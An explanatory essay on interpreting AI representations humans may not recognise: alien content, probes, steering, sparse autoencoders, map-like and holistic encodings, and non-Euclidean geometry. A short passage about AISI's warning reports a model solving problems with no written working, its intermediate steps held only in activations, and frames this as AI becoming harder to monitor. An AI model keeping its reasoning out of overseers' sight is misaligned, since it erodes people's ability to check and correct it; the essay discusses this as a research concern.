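# Interpreting AI representations that humans do not recognise: non-Euclidean, holistic and map-like encodings

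## The map-making AI and the question it raises

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained AI system is doing. Much of this work matches patterns inside the system to things people already have words for, such as cats, Paris or the position of the pieces in a board game. The matching could fail even with good tools, because of two different problems that are easy to confuse. The system might sort the world into categories that no human vocabulary covers, or it might hold ordinary information in a form that nobody would recognise as information.

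A thought experiment by two philosophers of language seems to involve both. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask what it would take for an AI to have alien content, meaning content that humans do not or cannot express. (Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or signal mean what it does.) They begin with a mild case, in which lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why, so people feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and GPS traces into a data-mining system. The system identifies a crucial factor and gives instances of it: some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. Perhaps no human category covers all of these, but people would still know that the system had produced a category, which some things fall under and others don't. They could try to learn it from examples or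 settle for the nearest category of their own.

With maps, that foothold goes. A map need not contain anything like a noun, a predicate, an "and" or an "every". Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI that makes map-like representations of places and things and is free to redesign its own methods, in search of better ways to represent whatever is worth representing. Its maps then move away from human ones in several ways:

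- The AI adopts projections (rules for carrying points on the Earth to points on the map) that use functions less and less natural to people.
- It represents spatial relations in a non-Euclidean geometry, with distances that no arrangement of points in flat space reproduces exactly.
- Or it represents them in a "sub-Hausdorff" topology. A topology keeps track of neighbourhoods and drops distances, and in a Hausdorff space any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. "Sub-Hausdorff" is not a standard term. Presumably it means a structure too weak to guarantee even that.
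- It merges spatial, temporal and sociopolitical relations in one scheme, so that two marks might sit close together for some mixture of geographical, historical and political reasons.
- It uses symbols holistically: a mark has its content only through its relations to the other marks, and no legend could explain the marks one at a time.

They write that at some point it would be "unsurprising" if the maps were wholly incomprehensible to people and could not be translated into anything people could recognise as a map or a meaningful representation. This conclusion is hedged, and the list of steps does not prove it. Their argument, that translation needs the same contents to be available on both sides, comes later and does not depend on maps.

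### Vehicle and content

How far the steps lead towards untranslatability depends on a distinction philosophers draw between a representation's vehicle and its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain it for neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the internal symbol, signal or activity that does the representing, and the content is the object, property, relation or state of affairs it represents. They complain that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the network's internal space and sometimes the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This ambiguity blurs the difference between asking what models represent and asking in what form they represent it.

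An unfamiliar form of representation can have familiar content. One example is a world map centred on the North Pole and drawn so that distances from the pole are correct. A place at latitude $\varphi$ (in radians, north positive) and longitude $\lambda$ goes to a point at distance $R(\pi/2-\varphi)$ from the centre, in the direction $\lambda$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius at the scale of the map. The result looks odd to anyone used to the usual classroom map. The South Pole, a single point, becomes the entire outer rim. Antarctica becomes a ring, and along the parallel at 60° south the map stretches east–west distances more than fivefold. Yet the map still shows where places are, and anyone who has the formula can invert it to recover the latitudes and longitudes.

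A subway map looks more familiar and is easier to misread. It has lines, dots and place names, like a town plan, but the gaps between dots usually don't indicate distance. Two stations a short walk apart may be drawn as far from each other as two suburbs miles apart. The map's content is the order of the stations and the places where lines meet, so a visitor who measures distances on it with a ruler has recognised the vehicle but misread the content.

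Cappelen and Dever push that possibility further. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, producing the sentence "Lucie is high risk" about a loan applicant. The sentence has English syntax, but they argue that this does not show that the model's output means that Lucie is high risk. Showing that would take a further, controversial argument about what gives the output its meaning. The model might be using English words for contents that have no truth conditions, such as complicated constraints on probability functions. They offer no evidence that GPT-3 or any other model does this, and claim only that the output's appearance does not rule it out. They also distinguish what content a signal has from how it gets that content. An AI's outputs could acquire familiar contents in an unfamiliar way, or alien contents in a familiar way.

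Seen this way, the steps in the map case differ in how much trouble they cause. An unnatural projection alters the vehicle, and whoever learns the function can undo it, as with the polar map. A non-Euclidean layout may be no worse. Merging spatial, temporal and political relations is more serious, because nobody might have a concept for the single kind of "closeness" that results. Holism is harder to place. It makes the vehicle difficult to read piece by piece, but this doesn't settle whether the content is also inexpressible. Cappelen and Dever say, right after discussing the maps, that the possibility of alien content is independent of the structure of the vehicle. If so, a map's bizarre structure is no better a guide to its content than the structure of an English sentence is, and a map that nobody can read might only show the layout of some streets.

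### Inside a network

An earlier story by Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, moves the problem from an AI's output to what happens inside it. Lucie applies for a mortgage. An AI called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, the bank turns her down, and she asks to see how the program works.

SmartCredit is a neural network with ten layers of 128 "neurons", small units of calculation, and about 150,000 connections between them. Lucie's financial and social media history enters the top layer as a list of about 100,000 whole numbers. Each neuron weights and combines numbers from the layer above, then applies a mathematical function to the result. In a standard network, a layer that receives the list $x$ computes $f(Wx+b)$, where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ is a list of constants and $f$ is a simple function applied to each entry. Each layer passes its output to the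 next, and the bottom layer produces a number between 1 and 1,000. To set the weights, the designers run millions of old credit cases through the network, compare each output with the score a human assessor gave, and let the program adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. If each neuron outputs one number, as in most real networks, an activation in a network of SmartCredit's size has 128 entries, and we can treat it as a point in a 128-dimensional space. Applicants with similar activations are close together in that space. Language models work the same way on a larger scale. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a rough figure of somewhere over 10,000 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a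 model that Anthropic released in 2024.

Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network, sees that its output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank answers that the number means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole yields an assessment of her. On the bank's account, the neuron's output in the mortgage network is holistic, like the symbols in the map case. Whether the bank is right is an empirical question, and interpretability researchers have been working on roughly that question since.

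Part of the answer depends on what counts as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found that neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers vary in how strictly they use the word. In the loosest sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Some researchers also require the information to be in a format that later stages of processing could use. The signal leaving the eye carries information about the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to reformat the signal a good deal before it can identify the object. In the strictest sense, the system must actually use the information. Answering Lucie's question requires something close to this strict sense, in which a representation is an internal pattern that tracks something and that the network uses to compute its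 output.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the condition that the pattern must be able to misrepresent things. Chalmers treats this condition as a check on theories of content, and doubts that it helps to settle what a given pattern represents. He does not require representations to resemble sentences. He argues that a mouse's map-like representation of places has content and can be true or false, even if that content is best specified as a spatial structure.

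### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some labelled property from activations. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained probes to predict the state of the board from its activations, such as whether a black tile was on square e4. The probes succeeded, which shows that the information is present in the activations. But correlations are easy to find, and a network may carry information that it never uses.

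Steering addresses this gap by changing an activation on purpose to see how the output changes. When researchers changed the Othello network's activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile. In language models, researchers usually steer by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this among the most direct tests of whether a pattern causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as the vector grows, changing roughly in proportion at first and then levelling off.

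A probe finds only what somebody has thought to label, which makes it a poor instrument for discovering alien content. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as

$$h \approx a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots + a_nd_n,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary and almost all of the amounts $a_i$ are zero for any one input. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million entries, of which around 100 were active at a time. One of them responded to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that entry, the model began to talk about the bridge obsessively. Chalmers, who recounts the study, notes that just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. Of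 the remainder he allows that some may correspond to information that is useful to the network and hard for people to interpret. Such entries would be a natural place to look for alien content, though an entry that nobody can name may also be an accident of the method.

People still have to name what an SAE finds. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) states the method's hopeful starting assumption that a sufficiently sparse code will naturally break activations into separate concepts that humans can interpret.

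### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs and steering vectors also share an assumption about vehicles, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network encodes each concept as a direction in activation space, and the concept's intensity as length along that direction. The more strongly the Golden Gate Bridge features in the input, the further the activation lies along the bridge direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper about whether people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. Its current use in machine learning spread after Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions.

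The strong version is that every concept works like this, and the weak version is that only some do. There is a lot of evidence for the weak version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the success of linear probes across many models and concepts, of steering along single directions, and of SAEs at scale. The success of linear probes is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a probe needs only a flat boundary with, say, the red things on one side. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that such a boundary does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating the concept. For example, the shift that turns a cube red might not turn a ball red.

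*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The evidence includes an experiment by Csordás and colleagues with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. In these networks, points close to the origin and points far out along the same axis represented different kinds of thing, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they would represent different amounts of the same thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

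This hypothesis is about the vehicles of representation, not their content, and that distinction matters for the map-maker's case. Even if the strong version had been true and every representation in every network had a simple form, the contents could still have been anything. An SAE can find a linear direction that represents something nobody has a word for, while a curved or tangled vehicle may represent something as ordinary as the calendar.

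### From printed maps to activations

Cappelen and Dever's maps are outputs that the AI produces for somebody to read, whereas interpretability researchers mostly study activations, which only later parts of the network use. Much of the thought experiment still applies to activations, including the distinction between vehicle and content. Activation space has distances and neighbourhoods, so researchers can turn the steps of the thought experiment into measurements, examining whether a cloud of activations is flat or curved and whether its parts have content separately, as they would with a map.

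The story of how the maps became strange applies less well to ordinary networks. The imagined AI redesigns its methods to get better representations, while an ordinary network's internal formats are a by-product of training to reduce error. Nothing in that process rewards a format for being legible or illegible to people. Baker and colleagues caution that whether a format is usable always depends on who or what decodes it. An encrypted file, for example, holds its original contents only for someone with the key and the means to apply it. A person's failure to interpret an activation is therefore weak evidence about its content, since the next layer may decode it easily.

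AI researchers have an advantage over the reader of an alien map, who may have only the map itself. Chalmers observes that researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, including what it would do under different conditions. They can change an activation, run the network again and see what happens. But, as Lucie complained, they can know every number without knowing what any of them represents.

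Reading activations has become more pressing because models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In its tests, according to the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Any intermediate steps the model took on those problems are recorded only in its activations.

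## What makes a representation map-like or holistic

If an activation in a neural network can be a map, this must be because of something maps do that doesn't depend on paper, and philosophers disagree about what that is. "Holistic" also has more than one meaning. The bank used the idea to explain why nobody could interpret Lucie's neuron, Cappelen and Dever use the word for marks that no legend could explain, and other philosophers use it for ordinary road maps.

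### Maps, sentences and pictures

Sloman (1971) made an early attempt from within AI to describe map-like representation. In *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued against colleagues who wanted robots to reason in formal logic. He contrasted "analogical" representations, such as maps, pictures and scale models, with "Fregean" ones, named after the logician Gottlob Frege. In an analogical representation, relations between the parts stand for relations between parts of the thing represented. A map shows that Leeds is north of London by placing the dot for Leeds above the dot for London, so it needs no extra symbol for "north of". Fregean representations work by applying functions to arguments. "The brother of the wife of Tom" applies "the wife of" to Tom, then "the brother of" to the result. The phrase's structure matches the steps for finding the man and doesn't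 resemble his own structure. *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations*, a later paper by Sloman, gives the example "the city 53 miles north of Brighton", which refers to London and contains the word "Brighton" even though Brighton is not part of London.

*Afterthoughts* corrects misreadings of analogical representation, and some of the corrections matter for networks. An analogical representation can be one-dimensional and discrete, like a list of names in order of height. Its relations also need not match those of its subject one for one. In a perspective drawing, "higher on the page" can mean higher up or further away, depending on whether the lines belong to a wall or a floor. So a list of 10,000 numbers can be map-like, just as a printed sheet can, provided that some relations among its parts mirror relations in the world.

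Pictures are also analogical, so maps must differ from them in some other way. According to Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, a map's markers can be as arbitrary as words, and simple maps use a fixed stock of markers, each with the same meaning wherever it appears. In a picture, the same small change to the marks may make little difference in one place and ruin the picture in another. Sloman gives the example of replacing a man in a picture with an elephant, which usually changes how much of the background is visible. Replacing "uncle" with "elephant" in "My uncle is in the garden" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

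The differences described so far are between vehicles, and on what the philosopher John Haugeland called the "canonical" account, kinds of representation differ only in this way. *Haugeland on Representational Genera* explains that, on this account, a sentence describing a dog and a picture of a dog can have the same content and differ only in how they relate to it. This fits Cappelen and Dever's claim that alien content is independent of the vehicle's structure. But formats do limit what a representation can express. Sloman doubted that any single two-dimensional analogical system could represent political, mechanical, musical and chemical structures together. The map-making AI attempts something close to this when it merges spatial and political relations. Sloman's doubt may not apply to activation spaces, though, because they have thousands of dimensions.

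### Moving one town

Sloman also claimed that when the world changes, we may only have to move one dot on a map, while a set of descriptions would need "very many changes". We can count these changes in an example. A flat map shows four towns, with coordinates in miles: A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0), C at (3, −4) and D at (3, 4). A new survey then finds that D is really at (3, 0), halfway between A and B.

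| Distance in miles | Old map | Map after moving D | List after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A to C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A to D | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B to D | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| C to D | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Moving D on the map changes three of the six distances. The last column shows what happens when somebody keeps the same information as six sentences and corrects only "D is 5 miles from A". Two of the other sentences are now out of date, and no flat map could match the list. If D is 3 miles from A and 8 from C, and A is 5 from C, then A has to lie on the straight line between D and C. That puts D at (−1.8, 2.4), about 8.2 miles from B rather than the 5 miles in the list. Each sentence is plausible alone, and the distances between any three towns are consistent, but all six distances together form a non-Euclidean set that nobody intended.

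With $n$ towns there are $n(n-1)/2$ distances, of which $n-1$ involve any given town. For 50 towns there are 1,225 distances, and moving one town can change 49 of them. The distances on a map stay consistent because they aren't independent. Fifty towns have 100 coordinates, and if we ignore the map's overall position and orientation, 97 numbers fix all 1,225 distances.

One objection is that a list of sentences could give coordinates instead of distances, so that a single edit, to "D is at (3, 0)", would be enough. Ian Pratt's 1993 theory of maps is roughly of this kind. It treats a map as a set of symbols paired with places, where each pair is true if the thing is at that place. Camp replies that on such a theory a reader has to infer the distances, whereas a real map already contains them. A reader can forget to redo an inference after an edit, but moving a dot on a map also changes its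 distance from the other dots, so a map with outdated distances "could not be drawn".

I think this reply works better against a list of distances than against a list of coordinates. With coordinates, nothing can go out of date until someone writes the distances down.

Sloman conceded in *Afterthoughts* that Fregean representations, suitably organised, can provide all the benefits of analogical ones. For example, a program with a good index can store an image as separate statements about the value at each pair of coordinates and still use information about which points are neighbours.

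An activation is also a list of coordinates, so a definition of maps that required ink on paper would exclude it. Camp allows for maps in computers and brains if their function is to represent something with a spatial structure, and if operations on their elements automatically produce matching changes in what they represent. Sloman adds that the program must have procedures that use the structure, and that it isn't enough for people to be able to describe it as analogical. Testing whether a network has a map of towns therefore involves finding the towns in the right arrangement in activation space, then moving one town and checking whether the network's answers about its neighbours change to fit.

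### Whether maps contain predicates

To predicate is to apply a description, such as "is mountainous", to a subject. If maps do this, a translator can look for names and predicates in a strange map, as in a strange language. Otherwise, that search will fail even when the map is meaningful.

Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi argued in 1999 that maps do predicate. On their theory, regions of a map work like names and colours work like predicates, so colouring a region blue is like writing "is sea" after the name of a place. The blue layer of the map is true if every blue region stands for sea and every other region stands for something that isn't sea. The whole map is true if all its layers are.

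Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, objects to the part about the other regions. If a map has a symbol for mountains, leaving it off a place means that the place has none. Rescorla calls this the Absence Intuition. Ordinary predication doesn't work this way, since "Paris is rainy" does not imply that Lyon is dry. He concludes that attaching a marker to a map builds meaning differently from attaching a predicate to a name.

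Whether leaving something off a map means that it isn't there depends on the map. Camp's example is a sketch of the route to a party, with a petrol station drawn beside a crucial turning. Nobody would take the sketch to mean that there are no other petrol stations on the way. Perhaps readers of official maps simply assume that the cartographer included everything relevant, as they would with an official list. Casati has since defended the original theory by comparing maps to inventories, where leaving an item out means that it isn't there.

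Camp rejects predication for other reasons. Language lets us say almost anything of almost anything, but putting a marker on a map always means that something is at that location. A map can't show that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting that person somewhere. Camp compares maps to family trees, in which a shared branch point can only mean shared ancestry. It is simpler to say that the branching itself means descent than to say that family trees have the full power of sentences and people happen to use it for a single topic. Likewise, the spatial layout of a map itself means spatial layout. A string of separate statements joined by "and" also doesn't explain the automatic updating in the example of the four towns.

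Maps can still be true or false. Camp suggests that a map is true if the things its markers stand for are arranged in some region of the world as the markers are on the map, in the respects that matter for that kind of map. A subway map could pass this test for the order of stations and fail it for distance. The predication dispute is about how a map comes to have its truth conditions, and a translator could accept Camp's side without giving up on translation.

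### Belief as a map

In an earlier paper, *Thinking with maps* (2007), Camp complained that philosophers pay little attention to maps, charts and diagrams when they theorise about the mind. One well-known exception is Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a map by which we steer, which several later philosophers took as an alternative to the idea that people think in an inner language.

Blumson's *Mental Maps* disputes two arguments that map-like representation differs from language-like representation. David Lewis held that mental representation is language-like to the extent that parts of the representation have parts of the content, and that belief is not language-like in this way if it is a map. Blumson answers that maps meet this condition too, since the lower half of a world map represents the southern hemisphere. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued that you can cut a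 map into jigsaw pieces in many ways, none of which has a special claim to give the map's basic units, whereas a sentence divides into words. Blumson replies that if you know the height of one contour line, the rule that each line is a fixed interval above or below its neighbour gives the heights of any number of lines, much as a rule of grammar gives the meanings of any number of phrases.

The jigsaw example suggests that map-like representations need not be holistic in Cappelen and Dever's sense, whoever is right about grammar. A map may have no smallest piece, but each jigsaw piece still shows its own area when the others are missing.

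Chalmers's account of map-like states avoids the dispute about grammar. He wants researchers to recover an AI system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards propositions such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*. A list of active concepts isn't enough, since "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the system represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. But on one standard view, propositions are structured like sentences, which excludes maps. Chalmers therefore proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", whose contents may be spatial structures or sets of possible worlds (all the ways things could be that would fit the map). He defines these attitudes broadly enough that a thermostat can have them.

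If a network has an internal map of the four towns, a researcher could record the layout itself as the content, which avoids having to choose which of its endless consequences to write out as sentences. But the layout doesn't reveal the system's attitude towards that content. Camp imagines drawing a plan of the estate she will build if she wins the lottery and handing it to an architect as an order. Once the house is built, the same plan could guide visitors. Similarly, a layout inside a network might record where things are, where the system is trying to put them, or where they would be if some supposition were true, and only the way the network uses the layout could settle which. Chalmers admits that probes suit belief-like states and don't obviously extend to goals.

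Describing content as a set of possible worlds also leaves out its format. Camp points out that, by this standard, anything we can assess for truth counts as propositional, and maps, pictures and sentences differ only in how they present the same information. Someone trying to predict what a network will do after one of its representations changes needs to know those differences. So Chalmers's proposal gives researchers a suitable form for writing down a map's content, but they still have to find out what the content is and how the network encodes it.

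### Content, storage and constraint

A representation is holistic in the strictest sense if each part has its content only through its relations to the rest. If the letters were erased from the map of the four towns after D's move, a reader who knows the true distances could still identify D, the only dot 3, 3 and 4 miles from the others, and C, the only one 4, 5 and 5 miles from the others. But A and B are each 3, 5 and 6 miles from the other towns, so nothing on the map distinguishes them. Relations alone may therefore settle what some marks stand for and leave others interchangeable. Donald Davidson's account of interpretation is somewhat similar, since the interpreter works out a person's beliefs and meanings together.

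People also call a system holistic when its storage is distributed, meaning that each item is spread over many units and each unit helps store many items. The remark in the bank that a single neuron's output means nothing by itself is good evidence for distributed storage, but much weaker evidence that the contents depend on each other.

When Camp calls maps holistic, she mostly means that changing one part forces other parts to change. Moving town D changes its distances to the other three towns. But D's dot stands for D before and after the move, and a legend could record that. An ordinary labelled map is therefore holistic in its constraints but not in its content. Interpretability methods that list separate ingredients, as an SAE does, can easily miss these constraints, because they might find all four towns but not the geometry that connects them.

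### Two patterns in two neurons

A small calculation shows how distributed storage and holistic content come apart. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network uses them to record how much a text is about harbours and how much it is about rain. Harbours push the activation in the direction (2, 1) and rain pushes it in the direction (1, 2). With amount $a$ of harbour and $b$ of rain, the activation is

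$$h = a(2,1) + b(1,2).$$

The directions overlap heavily, with an angle of about 37° between them where fully separate directions would be at 90°. If $a=3$ and $b=1$, the activation is (7, 5). Neither number means "harbour" or "rain", and each depends on both. But the next layer can recover the amounts exactly:

$$a = \frac{2h_1-h_2}{3}, \qquad b = \frac{2h_2-h_1}{3}.$$

If the rain rises to 4, the activation becomes (10, 11). Both neurons change, but the harbour reading stays at 3. Storage is as distributed as it can be across two neurons, yet the content of each amount stays the same when the other changes.

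Real networks represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. If a third feature, night, has the direction (1, −1), then one unit of rain plus one unit of night gives (2, 1), the same as one unit of harbour. The next layer cannot distinguish a rainy night from a harbour. A network can still work if few features are active at once and the confusing combinations are rare, and SAEs rely on that kind of sparsity. When this sparsity fails, the signal is ambiguous, but it doesn't follow that "rain" has no meaning apart from "night".

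### Editing one fact

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more drastic conclusion from distributed storage around 1990. They trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur". Its connections stored all sixteen together, so nobody could point to one part as the belief that dogs have fur, or say that this belief rather than another had caused a given answer. They argued that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. Chalmers, who cites their paper as a dissenting view, thinks a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them.

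Their argument is about connection weights, which store what a network has learned, rather than temporary activations, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose a neuron has weights (3, 1), and the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) represent queries about two different facts. The outputs are $3\times2+1\times1=7$ and $3\times1+1\times2=5$. Changing the weights to (5, 0) raises the first output to 10 and keeps the second at 5. Changing them to (4.2, 1.6) also raises the first to 10, but changes the second to 7.4. Both edits change every weight, but only the second edit damages the other fact. So spreading facts over shared weights doesn't by itself make them inseparable.

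Crowding facts into too few weights can make it impossible to change one fact alone. If the input (1, −1) is used to query a third fact, its answer must always equal the first answer minus the second, here 2. Unlike the constraints on a map, this one comes from a shortage of weights and needn't match anything in the world.

In the best-known attempt to edit a single fact in a language model, which Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-J, which completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped giving that answer, then restored the original activations a piece at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last step before the output, a middle layer mattered most, so they retrained that layer to produce "Rome". The edited model placed the tower in Rome and also advised people who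 wanted to see it to fly to Rome.

Follow-up tests the same year found limits to that second result, which looks like a map updating itself. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". It also handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately, as if the edit had attached to words rather than their meanings. These failures couldn't happen on a map, where putting the tower in Rome also gives Rome the tower. In this respect the edited model was more like the half-corrected list of distances. The tests are less direct evidence about unedited models. GPT-J may always have stored the two directions of the fact separately, or the edit may have been crude and bypassed a connection that ordinary training would have used.

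### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make a similar but broader claim in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They suspect that standard training tends to produce representations that are "fractured", meaning that one concept is split into disconnected copies that should constrain each other but don't, and "entangled", meaning that things that should be independent interfere with each other. They contrast this with a "unified factored" representation, which holds each regularity once and keeps independent things separate.

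Their main evidence is a pair of networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so researchers can display any neuron's output across all inputs as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from each generation, with no fixed target. The team trained the other, which has the same architecture, to copy the finished skull using stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.

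In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of patterns that becomes symmetric only at the output. Varying single weights in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

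The trained network might be just as orderly when viewed along different axes, as the harbour and rain amounts were. Kumar and colleagues tested this by re-expressing the activations along their main directions of variation, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still lost its shape and the Picbreeder skull still varied sensibly, which is good evidence against that possibility for the skull. But people had selected the Picbreeder images over many generations, and presumably kept those that varied in ways they liked, so it is not surprising that the parts of the Picbreeder skull match human ideas of a face. It is also unclear whether gradient descent caused the trained network's disorder. In earlier work, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when researchers gave it a target image instead of having people choose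 the images.

The evidence is thinner for language models. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. This suggests that it used separate routines for what should be one skill. GPT-4 got such sums right. Kumar and colleagues note that it may have unified the routines, or may only have learned enough separate ones to cover the cases, and that we can't tell which from its behaviour alone. The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute by asking a model questions.

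The mechanism is clearer in the Othello network, whose activations encode the state of the board. Later investigators found that the network computes the board state using many narrow local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved on A4 and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. A network can evidently build map-like content piecemeal, so a successful probe for the map gives little evidence about how the network would perform if the rules of the game changed.

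In response, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difficulty more generally. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data yet lead to different results after an intervention, and fractured representations are an example of this. Observing more ordinary outputs wouldn't expose them, but changing something inside the network might.

More thorough training can go with a more cleanly separated representation. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compared recurrent networks that had to accumulate evidence about several hidden variables. After one observation, the variables appeared cleanly separated in every network. By the last observation, they had become entangled in a network where the researchers had trained only the input and output connections, but remained separate in the fully trained network, as they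 did in an ideal statistical reasoner. The task was small, and the comparison relied on low-dimensional projections of the networks' estimates.

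## Non-Euclidean geometry and weaker topologies

Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI map-maker that represents spatial relations in a non-Euclidean geometry or a "sub-Hausdorff" topology. Mathematicians have worked with non-Euclidean and non-Hausdorff spaces for over a century, so we can say fairly exactly how each would affect a map. The idea that nobody could read the resulting maps is plausible partly because both terms sound forbidding.

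### Distances that no flat map can keep

A metric is a rule that assigns a distance $d(x,y)$ to every pair of points. The distance from a point to itself must be zero, and the distance between different points must be positive. It must be the same in both directions, and a detour must never be shorter than the direct route:

$$d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z).$$

This last condition is the triangle inequality. Straight-line distance satisfies all these conditions, and so does the number of stops between subway stations if trains run both ways. Driving time in a city with one-way streets usually doesn't, because the trip back may take longer.

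An isometry maps the points of one space into another without changing the distances between them. A set of points is Euclidean if an isometry can map it into a flat space with some number of dimensions, and non-Euclidean otherwise. The half-corrected list of distances between four towns satisfied the triangle inequality but was non-Euclidean in this sense.

The Earth's surface provides a less accidental example. Start at the North Pole, walk straight down to the equator, turn left, walk a quarter of the way round the world, turn left again and return to the pole. This triangle has three right angles, and each side is about 10,000 km long. Three equal distances are no problem for a flat map, which can show them as an equilateral triangle with angles of 60°. The trouble starts with a fourth point, the midpoint of the side along the equator. Like every point on the equator, it is 10,000 km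 from the pole. On the flat map it has to lie halfway along the bottom side, since it is 5,000 km from each end, and that puts it only

$$\sqrt{10{,}000^2-5{,}000^2}\approx 8{,}660\text{ km}$$

from the pole. No flat map can get all six distances right, and adding dimensions doesn't help, because the midpoint would still have to lie on the straight line between the two corners.

Every flat map of the world therefore distorts some distances, including the polar map that keeps distances from the North Pole correct, but people still read such maps all the time.

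### Inside a shape and through the space around it

The Earth's surface is non-Euclidean, but it lies in ordinary flat space. A straight tunnel from the North Pole to the equator would be about 9,000 km long, and the tunnel distances between all places on Earth fit together in flat three-dimensional space. Only the distances along the surface are non-Euclidean. They are part of the surface's intrinsic geometry, which depends on the lengths of paths within a shape and not on how the shape is placed in the space around it. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a tube brings opposite edges closer together through the air, but it doesn't stretch the paper, so small figures drawn on it keep their lengths and angles.

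Curvature measures how far a surface's intrinsic geometry departs from flatness. On a surface with the same curvature $K$ everywhere, the angles of a triangle with area $T$, in radians, add up to

$$\pi + KT.$$

A flat sheet has $K=0$, and the angles of a triangle on it add up to 180°. A sphere of radius $R$ has $K=1/R^2$. The triangle from the pole covers an eighth of the sphere, an area of $\pi R^2/2$, so its angles exceed 180° by $\pi/2$, or 90°. In hyperbolic geometry, $K$ is negative, so the surface bends like a saddle at every point and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°.

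An activation is a list of coordinates, so the straight-line distance between two activations is always Euclidean. A network's geometry can be non-Euclidean only if we measure distance in some other way. The activations might lie on a curved surface, as researchers have found for several concepts, and we could measure distance along that surface, as we do on a globe. Or later layers might compare activations by a rule that doesn't match straight-line distance. A claim that a network's representation is non-Euclidean is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how distance is measured.

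### Why trees suit hyperbolic space

Some sets of distances don't fit in flat space, however many dimensions it has. A simple example is a hub with three spokes of length 1, where the only way from one tip to another is through the hub, so any two tips are 2 apart. In flat space, a point that is 1 away from each of two tips that are 2 apart must be their midpoint. The hub would therefore have to be the midpoint of tips A and B, and also of tips A and C. But only one point is directly opposite A at the same distance from the hub, so B and C would have to be the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

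The hub is the smallest tree that branches. A tree is a network without loops, such as a family tree or a library classification. Most trees contain a hub, so flat space can't reproduce their distances exactly.

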